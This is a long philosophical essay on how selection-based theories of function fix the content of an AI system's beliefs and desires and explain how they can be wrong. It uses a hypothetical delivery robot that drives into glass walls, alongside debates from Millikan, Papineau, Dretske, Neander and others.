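# Malfunctioning beliefs and desires in AI systems: why states that are wrong in one domain are selected and kept

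## What does it mean to say that an AI system's belief or desire malfunctions?

In the philosophy of mind, a belief or desire malfunctions when it fails to do what it exists to do. A belief malfunctions when it is false, and a desire malfunctions when it drives behaviour away from the thing desired. Isolated malfunctions are common and need little explanation. It is harder to explain a state that works well in most of the conditions that shaped it but goes wrong every time in one of them. AI systems are a natural place to look for such states, because training exposes a system to a wide mix of conditions and tends to keep what does well overall. Whether the system itself is in error, or is only judged to be by the people who use it, depends on what gives the state its purpose.

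Consider a hypothetical robot that delivers parcels inside office buildings. Its makers trained it in many buildings, nearly all of which had solid walls and a charging dock close to the work. A few had glass walls, and a few had the dock at the far end of the site. During training, the robot developed an internal state, K. K switches on when the camera image is unbroken, with no edge or object across the middle, and the robot drives forward while K is on. In an ordinary corridor, an unbroken image means that the way is clear. But the image is also unbroken in front of a clean glass wall, because the camera picks up the corridor on the far side, so the robot drives into every glass wall it faces.

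The robot also has a state D. Between deliveries it checks its battery, and if the charge is 50 points or less out of 100, D switches on and sends it to the dock. It always charges for 15 minutes, which adds 10 points, and then goes back to work. When the dock is near, the round trip uses 3 points, so a robot that leaves with 50 returns with 57. At a site where the dock is far away, the round trip uses 14 points, so the robot returns with 46. D switches on again at the next check, and after the second trip the robot has 42. It keeps making trips to the dock, losing 4 points each time, until its battery is flat.

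### Belief, desire and content

Philosophers and computer scientists have long distinguished beliefs from desires by what they represent, and *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows this tradition. A belief is a state that represents how things are and guides behaviour accordingly; it can be true or false. A desire is a state that represents an outcome and drives behaviour towards it; it can be satisfied or frustrated.

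Beliefs and desires differ in what has to change when they don't match the world. A surveyor's drawing and an architect's drawing of the same house may be identical. But if the house differs from the drawings, the surveyor corrects the drawing, while the architect's builders correct the house. Beliefs are like the surveyor's drawing and desires are like the architect's, a difference philosophers call *direction of fit*.

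A state's *content* is what it is about, which is the condition that makes a belief true or the outcome that satisfies a desire. Suppose that K's content is that the way ahead is clear, and D's is a fuller battery. Then K is false in front of glass, and D produces the opposite of what would satisfy it at the distant-dock sites. Both verdicts depend on the content. If K represented only that the camera image is unbroken, it would be true in front of the glass, and the crash would need some other explanation. If D were a desire only to be at the dock, every trip would satisfy it.

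We can't say that a state is wrong without first saying what it is about, and a state that could never be wrong would not be a representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent, or to represent something as so when it is not, as essential to genuine representation. For example, a state that occurred in many different conditions and counted as correct in all of them would not be a belief that the way is clear. The hardest part of the subject is explaining how a state comes to have one content and not another, and the answer considered here starts from the idea of a function.

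### What a function is

With every beat, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise is useful to doctors, but the heart is for pumping, and the noise is a by-product. This is because pumping kept earlier animals alive long enough to have offspring, which is part of the reason there are hearts today, while the thumping did nothing to help hearts persist.

The etiological theory of function (from the Greek for "cause") generalises this. On this theory, a thing has the function of doing F if it, or earlier things of its kind, did F in the past, and this helps explain, through a process of selection, why the thing exists or is still there.

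In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, made the explanation historical: the thing is a copy of earlier things that actually performed the function, and it exists because they performed it. She denies that her analysis overlaps with Wright's, since his "because" did not refer to past causes. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defended a version for biology, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Selection need not work on genes, however. Millikan's definition also covers learned behaviour, customs, words and tools, and other philosophers have appealed to learning and conditioning. Whether training a neural network also counts as this kind of selection is a separate question.

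The theory is useful for thinking about error because it allows a thing to have a function that it does not perform. Millikan's examples are a diseased heart that cannot pump and a defective can opener that cannot open a can. *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (Nanay, 2014) adds a heart that skips a beat, which keeps its function even while failing to perform it. A thing may even fail to perform its function most of the time. Millikan observes that most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, although attracting one is still their function.

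She makes a related point about the conditions in which a thing works. A mouse runs from a cat under normal conditions, but not under water or at a thousand degrees Fahrenheit. Normal conditions have to be something like those in which the behaviour actually helped the mouse's ancestors to survive, rather than the average conditions for mice. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of outer space, but nobody would conclude that the purpose of the remaining mouse's escape behaviour had changed. For K, normal conditions are corridors in which an unbroken image went with a clear way ahead, and they would remain so even if the whole fleet were moved into glass-walled offices.

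The function also affects how one describes D. On the most widely held theory of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The simplest form of this theory has the awkward result that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Similarly, at a distant-dock site D disposes the robot to do things that empty the battery, so the simple theory would count D there as a successful desire for an empty battery. A refined version says that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. Millikan and David Papineau instead hold that a desire has the function of producing its own satisfaction, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. On that view, D can remain a desire for charge while it drains the battery, provided that it has the right history.

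Robert Cummins offers the best-known alternative to the view that functions depend on history. He holds that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. On this account, clouds have the function of making rain within the water cycle, even though they have no purpose. Millikan grants that scientists use the word "function" this way, but objects that a part that cannot make its contribution would then have no such function. A diseased heart that cannot pump blood would not have the function of pumping it, so it could not count as malfunctioning.

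Nanay's objection is more fundamental. The etiological theory determines a heart's function by what other hearts did, so it needs a criterion for what counts as a heart, and the most plausible one (having the function of pumping) is circular. He proposes instead that a trait has the function of doing F if doing F *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, even when the trait is not doing F now. On this account, a heart that fails to pump can still have the function of pumping, so the historical theory is not the only one that allows for malfunction. Nanay also excludes beliefs and desires from his account and applies it only to simpler states that lie directly between perception and movement. Paul Sheldon Davies denies that historical theories can accommodate malfunction at all, while Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, argues that they can.

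The etiological theory still has one important attraction for K and D. It ties what a state is for to why the state is there, so a single history might explain both why the robot has K and why K counts as wrong in front of glass.

### Three complaints that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a robot's belief or desire has malfunctioned may be making any of three complaints. These are often true together, but each can be true without the others.

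One meaning is that the state is false or self-defeating. The belief K is false in front of glass because the way is not clear, and the desire D is self-defeating at the distant dock because it makes the robot lose charge. The standard is the system's own in the sense that it comes from the content of the robot's states. Defenders of the etiological view generally treat such standards as descriptions of what a thing is for and whether it is doing it, much as a biologist might say that a gland is failing. It does not follow that the robot ought to do anything about the malfunction.

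Another complaint is that the mechanism is broken. Suppose a cable comes loose and K stays on regardless of what the camera picks up. The robot now has a defect, but K may still be true, because the corridor may happen to be empty. In the original story, K is false even though the camera, wiring and software are all as training left them.

The last complaint is that the designers or customers dislike the result. They will certainly dislike a robot that hits glass. But they might equally dislike a true belief, such as the belief that an office door is unlocked, if it leads the robot into a room the client wanted to keep private. They might also be glad of a false belief, since a robot that represents people as nearer than they are will slow down early, and its makers may prefer that. The designers' preferences are a standard outside the system, and whether a state meets that standard doesn't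 determine whether it is right or wrong by its own content.

The word "malfunction" does not apply equally well to the first two complaints. In a broad sense, a state malfunctions whenever it fails to do what selection kept it for. In a narrow sense, it malfunctions only if a defect in the system causes that failure. K in front of glass could count as a malfunction only in the broad sense, and some philosophers would rather call it a mismatch between an intact mechanism and its surroundings.

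### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called *weights*. The weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use the system. *Activations* are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they change with each input, such as a camera frame or a user's question. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) connects this with an old philosophical distinction between standing beliefs, which people keep while asleep, and beliefs that are active at a given moment. In a language model, the weights would store the standing beliefs and the activations would carry the active ones. Similarly, when K is on, it is a pattern of activations, while the robot's readiness to go into K lies in its weights. Training acts on the weights, so it builds up, keeps or removes this readiness.

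Training changes the weights in a great many small steps, usually by a method called gradient descent. The procedure takes a measure of error, L, works out for each weight w how L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a little the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η sets the size of the step. The main forms of training differ in where the measure of error comes from. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers, for example by labelling ten thousand photographs of corridors "clear" or "blocked", and L measures how far the network's answers are from those labels. In next-word pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, the answers come from ordinary text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every possible next fragment of text), and each step raises the probability of the word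 that came next in the text. For example, after the words "unhappy in its own" in the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the model learns to make "way" more likely.

Reinforcement learning trains a system without showing it the right answers. The system acts and receives a score called a reward, and each training step makes actions that brought more reward than expected more likely in similar situations. Chatbot developers commonly add a round of reinforcement learning after pre-training, with rewards based on how people or other AI systems rated the model's responses.

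An engineer could train the delivery robot by labelling images, or by rewarding deliveries and subtracting points for collisions. Either way, the robot acquires K and D because they happened to reduce error or increase reward in the training buildings, and nobody programs them in directly.

### Whether present systems have beliefs and desires

The example stipulates that the robot has a belief and a desire. Experts are deeply divided over whether any real system has them, according to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). Some hold that language models only predict text and that talk of their minds is false, or that systems which did not evolve lack the history that real mental content requires. Others treat such talk as a useful fiction. The paper develops a third position, that language models may warrant limited attributions of belief-like and desire-like states, as a matter of degree.

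Behavioural evidence that models have beliefs has grown stronger as models have become more capable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a single underlying state of belief fits a model's various outputs well enough to predict them. This description did not fit early models especially well, but highly capable models are coherent enough that it predicts their behaviour well. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire imply that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, can have both. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception, because its adherents can object that the inner workings of these systems differ too much from those of humans.

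Goldstein and Levinstein take a middle position. They find good evidence that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether these amount to beliefs and desires. The most serious obstacle, they think, is that slightly rewording a prompt can change what the model does, which makes it hard to attribute to the model a single goal that it pursues by various means. Agents that write software over many steps look more promising, but their goals come from the user's instructions, and nothing carries over from one session to the next. One could reply that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires.

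We can ask about malfunction without settling this dispute, because the question is conditional. If a trained system has beliefs and desires, what would make them wrong by the system's own standard, and why would training produce and keep such states?

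## How does a history of selection fix what a state is about?

The simplest theory of content is that a state is about whatever causes it. If tigers cause a state in an animal's brain, that state is about tigers. But when a state has a second cause, the theory can't count its response to that cause as an error. Both clear corridors and glass walls switch K on, so K would mean "the way is clear or there is glass ahead". K would then be true whenever it is on, even when the robot hits the glass.

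If a belief is about whatever causes it, it can never be wrong, because the cause of any apparent error counts as part of what the belief is about. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B"). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Under this account, she believes that there is a cat or a small fox, so she is right.

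A similar problem arises if we identify what a desire is for by its effects. David Papineau points out in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993) that a desire has unintended consequences as well as the intended one, so its object cannot simply be whatever results from it. D leads to a fuller battery at some sites and an emptier one at others, but it would be odd to conclude that the robot wants its battery to be either fuller or emptier.

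The problem also arises for researchers trying to work out what the parts of a neural network represent. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about this research, imagines a pattern of activations that occurs in response to horses and sometimes to a cow at night. Someone who looked only at correlations might conclude that the pattern represents both, when it may represent only horses and sometimes misrepresent a cow as a horse. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlations alone cannot settle what a network's states represent. They also cite a mathematical result that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and whatever property a researcher is looking for.

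Counting only the causes that operate in good conditions requires knowing which conditions are good. We can't define those as the conditions in which K is true without already knowing what K means.

### Why glass drops out of the content

The etiological view distinguishes K's two causes by the part each played in K's history. We can assume for now that training is a kind of selection. Early on, the robot has a slight tendency to go into K when the image is unbroken and to drive forward when K is on. Rewards for progress along clear corridors strengthen the tendency, and penalties for hitting glass weaken it. After thousands of corridors the tendency is strong, because the rewards outweighed the penalties.

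An explanation of why the robot has K has to mention clear corridors, because K would have disappeared without them. It doesn't have to mention glass, because K would have developed at least as easily in buildings that had none. So K means that the way is clear, and when the robot is in front of glass, K is a false belief that the way is clear.

*Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) gives a general formula for what a state represents. If a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the system's purpose is to bring about a result E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. For example, if R is K, B is driving forward and E is reaching the far end of the corridor, then C is that the way is clear.

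This doesn't depend on how often K is right. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for eagles, and monkeys that hear it look up. Papineau supposes that they call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes cause the vast majority of calls. The call would still mean an eagle, because looking up at a cloud is wasted effort and only real eagles explain why monkeys have the call. Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, makes the same point about cockroaches, which run when fine hairs on their abdomens detect a rush of air. The state that triggers the run means that there is a predator, though it is probably false most of the time.

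A false belief can still lead to success by luck. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, unaware that the stream has dried up, and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief is false, because the belief's function was to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and the stream had none.

A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objected that error has nothing to do with this kind of history. The commenter argued that a "horse" state that occurs in front of a cow is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. This is a useful practical test, and K might well fail it too. But a prediction can itself be true or false, so we would still have to explain what makes it a prediction of one thing rather than another.

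### The frog and the black speck

Whenever driving forward succeeded, the corridor was clear and the camera image was unbroken. So it isn't obvious why K should be about the corridor rather than the image. Philosophers have mostly debated this question using frogs as the example.

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In the wild, such things are often flies, and flies are food. The brain state that triggers the tongue could mean that there is a small, dark, moving thing, or a fly, or food. If someone flicks a dark plastic bead past the frog, the state is true on the first reading and false on the other two. With a nutritious pellet, "food" is true as well, but "fly" is still false. Selection doesn't obviously favour one reading, because the frogs that caught small, dark, moving things also caught flies and got fed.

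For Millikan, a state's content depends on the mechanism that uses the state. She calls the frog's visual system the *producer* of the state and the mechanism that controls its tongue the *consumer*. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led selection to keep it. The tongue mechanism's job is to feed the frog, and it could do this only when there was food within reach, so the state means that there is food there. It doesn't mean that there is something dark there, because a fly's darkness didn't feed the frog. Similarly, the motor system that uses K could get the robot down a corridor only when the way was clear, so K means that the way is clear, not that the image is unbroken.

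Critics object that the frog needed much more than food. It also needed the fly to be free of infection, no crow to be standing nearby, oxygen and gravity, and critics find it implausible that the frog's state represents all of this. Several interpreters of Millikan deal with oxygen and gravity by counting only conditions specific to the state, which excludes anything the frog needs whether or not the state is on. Millikan replies about the infected fly that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infection, so the visual system can't have had the function of producing a state that matched uninfected food.

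The second answer poses more of a problem for K, because the robot's camera cannot tell a clear way from a clean glass wall, much as a frog's eye cannot tell a healthy fly from an infected one. A defender could say that an unbroken image did carry information about a clear way in the corridors where K worked, but the same argument could be made about the frog and healthy flies.

Papineau reaches the same content for K by starting with desires. In his 1993 version, a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it is working with. If a woman wants food and goes to the fridge, her belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that would make the trip succeed. Whether the robot is carrying a parcel or heading for its dock, driving forward satisfies its desire only if the way is clear, so K's content is that the way is clear.

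In practice no action depends on a single belief, and the robot also has to be right about which corridor it is in. Papineau proposes to find the conditions under which sets of beliefs lead to success, and then to compare the sets that contain K. But even a robot with no false beliefs can skid on a wet floor, so true beliefs don't guarantee success, and it is unclear how he should adjust the theory to allow for this.

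Beliefs that help *because* they are false pose a further problem. Natural selection may have given people a tendency to believe, before a battle, that they won't get hurt, since this stops them flinching. It then seems that they are supposed to have the belief even when they will get hurt. Papineau replies that preventing flinching is a special purpose of this belief, separate from the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to satisfy desires. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who wants above all to remain unscathed. The false belief gets Cuthbert to fight, but it would get him what he wants only if it were true.

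Fred Dretske looked instead at the information a state carries. On his account, R indicates C only if C is the case and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can acquire that function through learning. When an animal's internal state is sensitive to some feature of its surroundings and leads to rewarded behaviour, learning strengthens the link between the state and the behaviour, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that feature. K's history fits this description well, except that the way was not always clear when K occurred. To say that K ever indicated a clear way, Dretske would have to treat the absence of glass as a background condition. Millikan doesn't need to do this, because on her theory K only had to match a clear way often enough for the motor system to benefit.

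Dretske himself saw that a state's function of indicating something might not settle what the state is about. Some ocean bacteria have tiny internal magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held near the water can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but one could equally say that their function is to indicate magnetic north, in which case there was no error.

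Dretske's solution in 1986 was to require that the creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If the robot could learn to switch K on by sonar as well as by camera, and then by other sensors, no fixed list of signals would capture what K was for. The signals would have only one thing in common, which is that they occurred when the way was clear. But K as described has only the camera, so under this requirement it would have no definite content. Dretske later appears to have dropped the requirement as a general condition on content, and philosophers still disagree about whether it would have solved the problem.

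Neander's theory has a different implication for the robot. She holds that a sensory state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it was selected to respond to. A mechanism responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. Nutritional value makes no difference to what a frog sees, so selection can't have favoured a visual system for responding to it. The frog's state therefore means that there is something small, dark and moving. It refers to the object rather than the pattern of light on the retina because the visual system responded to the light as a means of responding to the object. A frog that snaps at a bead is right about what it sees, but a frog with damage to its thalamus, a region deep in the brain, is wrong when it snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own legs, as it may do.

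By the same reasoning, K would mean something like "nothing visible is in the way". This is true in front of a clean glass wall, so the robot's belief would not be malfunctioning there. K would be false only if, for example, a loose cable kept it on in front of a brick wall.

Neander intends her theory only for sensory states, so she and Millikan could each be right about a different part of the same system. According to mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents the surface features of objects first and their deeper properties afterwards. The robot might similarly have an early visual state that means nothing visible is in the way, and a later state, used for driving, that means the way is clear. If a single state does both jobs, we have to choose between the theories before we can say that it is false.

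Nicholas Shea's theory is perhaps the easiest to apply to trained networks. He looks for results that a system produces robustly, that is, across a range of inputs and conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify. Selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must also have stabilised the result, although Shea allows design to count too. Finally, the system must produce the result using internal states that have some usable relation to the world, such as a correlation. The robot can reach a desk from many starting points, training has stabilised this ability, and K's correlation with a clear way helps to explain it. So Shea's theory should also imply that K means the way is clear. Landau and Keren recommend his approach for language models because it doesn't require evolution. Some critics think that Shea's conditions are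 too easy to meet, and his theory may have the same difficulty with infected flies as Millikan's.

Some philosophers think there may be no single correct answer about what the frog's state represents, and regard this as harmless. Bergman compares the indeterminacy to the vagueness of ordinary words and argues that it needn't spread to human beliefs. It would matter more for K, because if nothing settles whether K is about the corridor or the image, nothing settles whether K is wrong in front of glass.

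### What a desire is for

The matching rule for desires is that a desire's content is the result that explains why selection kept it. In most of the training buildings, the trips D caused to the dock left the robot with more charge, which let it deliver more parcels. D survived training for this reason, so it is a desire for a fuller battery. The losses at distant docks don't help explain why the robot has D, so they aren't part of its content.

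The difficulty is that D has a chain of useful effects, all of which helped to keep it. It turns the robot round, brings it to the dock, raises the charge, makes more deliveries possible and so earns more reward. Papineau picks out what he calls the *specific function*, the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to produce when we divide the system into its components. A heart's specific function is to pump, and it still performs that function if the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed. Similarly, a desire for water has performed its function once the water is in the body, even if the stomach then fails to absorb it.

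This is a good reason to deny that D is a desire for reward. It is less clear that it makes D a desire for charge. One could say that charging is the dock's function and that D's function is only to get the robot to the dock, which D does even on trips that drain the battery. Similar disputes arise over the goals of real trained systems.

Many desires also have no history of success. Nobody's ancestors benefited from wanting to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, and wanting sunny weather does nothing to bring it about. Papineau could reply that basic desires and beliefs give content to their concepts, which people can then recombine into new desires. This seems plausible, though someone would still have to work out the details.

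### Contents that a creature seems unable to grasp

Paul Pietroski objects that selection can give a state a content that the creature doesn't seem capable of having. He imagines the kimu, creatures that could not see colour until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the rising sun. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

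On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf here. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would go and join them. Pietroski thinks it is much more natural to say that B means red and that the kimu like seeing it.

Millikan accepts her theory's result. She distinguishes the properties a state represents from the properties that cause it, and points out that without this distinction a tortoise could not represent food, since nutritional value is invisible. Carolyn Price adds that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than a desire to see red. But seeing red might be reason enough for a creature that enjoys it, and when cognitive scientists assign contents, they may not be trying to make behaviour look reasonable. Neander's theory avoids the problem, because the kimu's visual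 system was selected to respond to red.

Someone could make the same complaint about K, since the robot drives up to glass as readily as the kimu walk up to the flag. But the kimu climb the hill to see red, and the absence of snorf is a side benefit, whereas K makes the robot drive forward, which requires first of all that the way be clear. "The way is clear" is therefore less of a stretch as the content of K than "no snorf here" is as the content of B. The case for this content would be even stronger if the robot could check its path in more than one way, or if it used K for something besides driving.

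### Wrong in the same way every time

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories of this kind cannot properly allow a state to be wrong in the same way every time. Her main example is colour. If nothing were really coloured, every experience of something as red would be false, but the experiences would still be useful. You could find your car in a car park by looking for red, provided you misrepresented it as red each time. This would work because the experiences track something else, such as the way surfaces reflect light. But on the etiological view, they would then represent that other property and so be true.

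She allows that such a theory can accommodate a consistent error if conditions have changed since the state evolved. But she argues that such an error will not last, because selection continues and the state's content eventually changes to match whatever the state now usefully tracks. The theory cannot accommodate what she calls "clean" cases, in which a false state is useful, persists over generations and has a dependable cause. In her view, the theory allows a state to be false only when something else has also gone wrong.

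Artiga agrees that the theory excludes these cases but doesn't see why that is a problem. If a state represents whatever explains its selection, it obviously can't represent anything else. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, replies that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly from a theory.

She argues in part that some consistent errors would explain behaviour well. People can recognise a dictionary in the dark by its weight, but they may infer that it will be hard to lift on the Moon. Perhaps they represent heaviness as a property of the dictionary itself, which is always false, while tracking a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. A defender of the etiological view could answer that the feeling of weight is accurate and the error is in a separate belief about what weight is.

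She also objects that the theory makes it too easy to prove that colours exist, because we could infer it from the usefulness of our experiences without examining the surfaces of objects. Artiga thinks such inferences are respectable. For example, scientists who doubt that humans evolved a fear of spiders point out that only about 0.1 per cent of spider species are poisonous. They assume that such a fear could have evolved only if there had been enough dangerous spiders in the past.

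Suppose an engineer rewards a different robot for slowing down early around people. It develops a state that comes on when someone is two metres away and makes it brake as other robots do at one metre. On the etiological view, the state correctly represents the person as two metres away, because braking at that distance was rewarded. The theory therefore gives up a description we might want to use, that the robot falsely believes everyone is a metre closer than they are.

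K's error is different, because K is true in ordinary corridors. It more closely resembles the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than an identical one does among small circles. People make this mistake every time, but Artiga points out that the mechanism for judging size exists because it is right in most other situations. Mendelovici agrees that the etiological view can handle persistent illusions, and suggests that one might describe them as isolated errors in a generally accurate system. Her objection therefore doesn't apply to K.

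### Whether a state could be wrong everywhere

On the etiological view, K can be wrong in front of every glass wall only because it was right elsewhere. K got its content from the clear corridors, and without that content it could not be false. K also has this content partly because driving into glass did not work. If some of the glass walls had been automatic doors that opened when the robot touched them, driving forward would have worked there too, and K might have come to mean only that the robot can get through, which would have been true in front of those doors.

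A state with the right history can later become false everywhere. Artiga supposes that flies die out and toads keep snapping at other things. The toads' states would still represent flies, and would be wrong every time. K would be in the same position if builders put a glass wall across every corridor in the world. New selection could end the toads' error by changing what their states represent, although Artiga notes that this might take centuries. A network whose weights stay fixed after training undergoes no new selection, so K would keep its old content for as long as people used the robot.

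A state can even be false from the beginning if it belongs to a system of states that is usually right. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar, and on Millikan's theory one rule connects all the possible dances with directions and distances. Mendelovici observes that if, by some fluke, there were never any nectar in a certain direction from any hive, a dance for that direction would always be false. She doesn't regard this as a clean case, because it depends on the fluke. But a robot could easily be in a similar situation. It might have a state whose strength varied with the length of clear corridor ahead, and the reading for 40 metres might occur only in front of one kind of glass partition. That reading would never have been true or helped the robot, but it would still mean 40 metres, because the other readings had been right often enough to fix the scale.

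## Can training or design supply the right kind of history?

K's content depends on the assumption that training is a kind of selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the etiological view usually allow functions to arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process". It's debatable whether training a network is similar enough. If it isn't, K has no function and can't be false, even when the robot hits a glass wall.

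### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ. An engineer could imitate it by building a thousand robots with slightly different weights and running them all for a week. She would scrap the worst 900 and replace them with copies of the best 100, making small random changes to each copy. After many rounds, most of the robots might have something like K, because robots with K delivered more parcels and so she copied them more often.

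Gradient descent normally adjusts the weights of a single network, without copying it or discarding competing networks. Its changes also aren't random. If a stronger link between K and the motors would reduce the error, gradient descent strengthens the link, whereas the engineer with a thousand robots has to wait for a random change to do it.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is still enough like natural selection to confer functions. Weights that reduce error tend to stay, as do traits that help an organism to reproduce. They see the direction of the changes as the crucial difference between the two processes, but they don't think it matters, because both processes optimise something. This gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

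Variation probably doesn't have to be random for selection to give a trait a function. According to the etiological theory, a trait's function is what it did in the past that explains why it is still there, however it first arose. Even if some chemical had caused only helpful mutations, hearts would still be for pumping blood.

But a tendency towards some result can't be enough to establish a function. A marble in a bowl rolls to the lowest point, and nobody thinks that the marble's function is to be there. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, mentions a similar counterexample to Wright's theory, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Butlin follows Shea in accepting natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate sources of function, without looking for one definition that covers both and excludes the leak.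 Both build complex systems that can bring about results in varied conditions. He adds that learning itself has a function, because either evolution or a designer produced it. The same is true of gradient descent, but not of the leak or the marble.

A harder problem is that a gradient is partly a forecast of the effect a small change in a weight would have, so a training step can move a weight to a value that has not yet had any effect. Natural selection can't favour a trait before the trait has had effects. But the next training step measures the error again with the new value in place, and moves the weight back if the change made things worse. By the end of training, K has taken part in thousands of runs, and the robot still has K because of how those runs went.

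### Selection without reproduction

Millikan's definition of function applies to copies of earlier things, and it isn't obvious that gradient descent copies anything. She thinks trial-and-error learning creates functions because each performance of a rewarded behaviour copies earlier ones. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, suggests it may be more accurate to say that an animal learning this way *retains* one disposition over others.

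Garson proposes that a trait's function is whatever activity contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means lasting better than the alternatives did. His main example is the synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. Synapses don't have offspring, but the brain keeps some and loses others depending on what they do. Garson argues that there is no good reason to require reproduction, because the reasons for accepting the historical theory apply equally to retention. A history of retention distinguishes a function from a lucky accident, explains why the trait is there, and allows the trait to have a function it can no longer perform.

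A network's weights are a lot like synapses, but applying the theory to them faces two obstacles. Garson offers it as a theory of biological function and doesn't claim it covers artefacts. The theory also requires a population, which *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defines as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. This requirement stops the theory from giving functions to hard pebbles on a beach merely because they outlast soft ones. Several critics have attacked the requirement.

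The tendencies inside a single network might count as a population, even though the network itself does not. Suppose that early in training the robot has a weak tendency to drive forward when the image is unbroken, and another to drive forward when the floor is evenly lit. If the first soon gets the robot down most corridors, little error is left for the second to correct, so training strengthens it less. Each tendency's success therefore affects how much the other is strengthened, roughly as Garson requires. It would be odd to accept the thousand robots as a population but reject the tendencies within one robot, since both procedures could produce the same K for much the same reason.

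Millikan also allows *derived* functions, which a thing gets from the mechanism that produced it. K could have one without having competed with anything. A chameleon's skin can take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, and the pattern still has the function of matching the leaves behind it, because that is what the colour-changing mechanism is for. Engineers use gradient descent because it produces states that reduce error, so K could get its function from gradient descent in the same way.

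### What each stage of training selects for

If training confers functions, those functions depend on what the training rewarded. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this to the stages of training a language model. In next-word pre-training, only the probability of the next word affects the weights. If the most common way to continue a sentence is false, pre-training does not discourage it. The model as a whole therefore acquires the function of producing probable text.

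In the later stage of training that Williams considers, people compare the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer and rewards the model accordingly. Training can then discourage a false answer *because* it is false. Williams concludes that this stage can give the model the function of producing appropriate answers, including true ones. He notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which asks how a network's internal numbers could be about anything beyond text.

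Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and for a while hardly anyone notices. Two language models trained before the move still answer "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital. This answer is a success for a model that had only pre-training, because "Warsaw" is still what people usually write, but a failure for a model that had later training that rewarded true answers.

This depends on the people who rate the answers. A rater who doesn't know the facts may prefer a confident mistake, and training will then favour answers that raters find convincing. The delivery robot could have a similar problem. If the people who labelled its training photographs often missed glass, they would have marked some glass walls "clear". Training would then have reinforced K when it came on in front of glass, and K might mean only that a person would call the way clear. There is a stronger case that K is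 false in front of glass if the robot learned from its own collisions.

Even if pre-training rewards only probable text, a pre-trained model's internal states may be about other things. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, but it doesn't follow that a frog's states are all about reproduction. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word. They describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A separate classifier, given only the model's activations, identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different board position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

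So the model has states that match the board and help it predict legal moves, which is plausibly why training kept them. On the etiological view, such a state would be false if it marked an occupied square as empty, even though training never directly rewarded the model for being right about the board.

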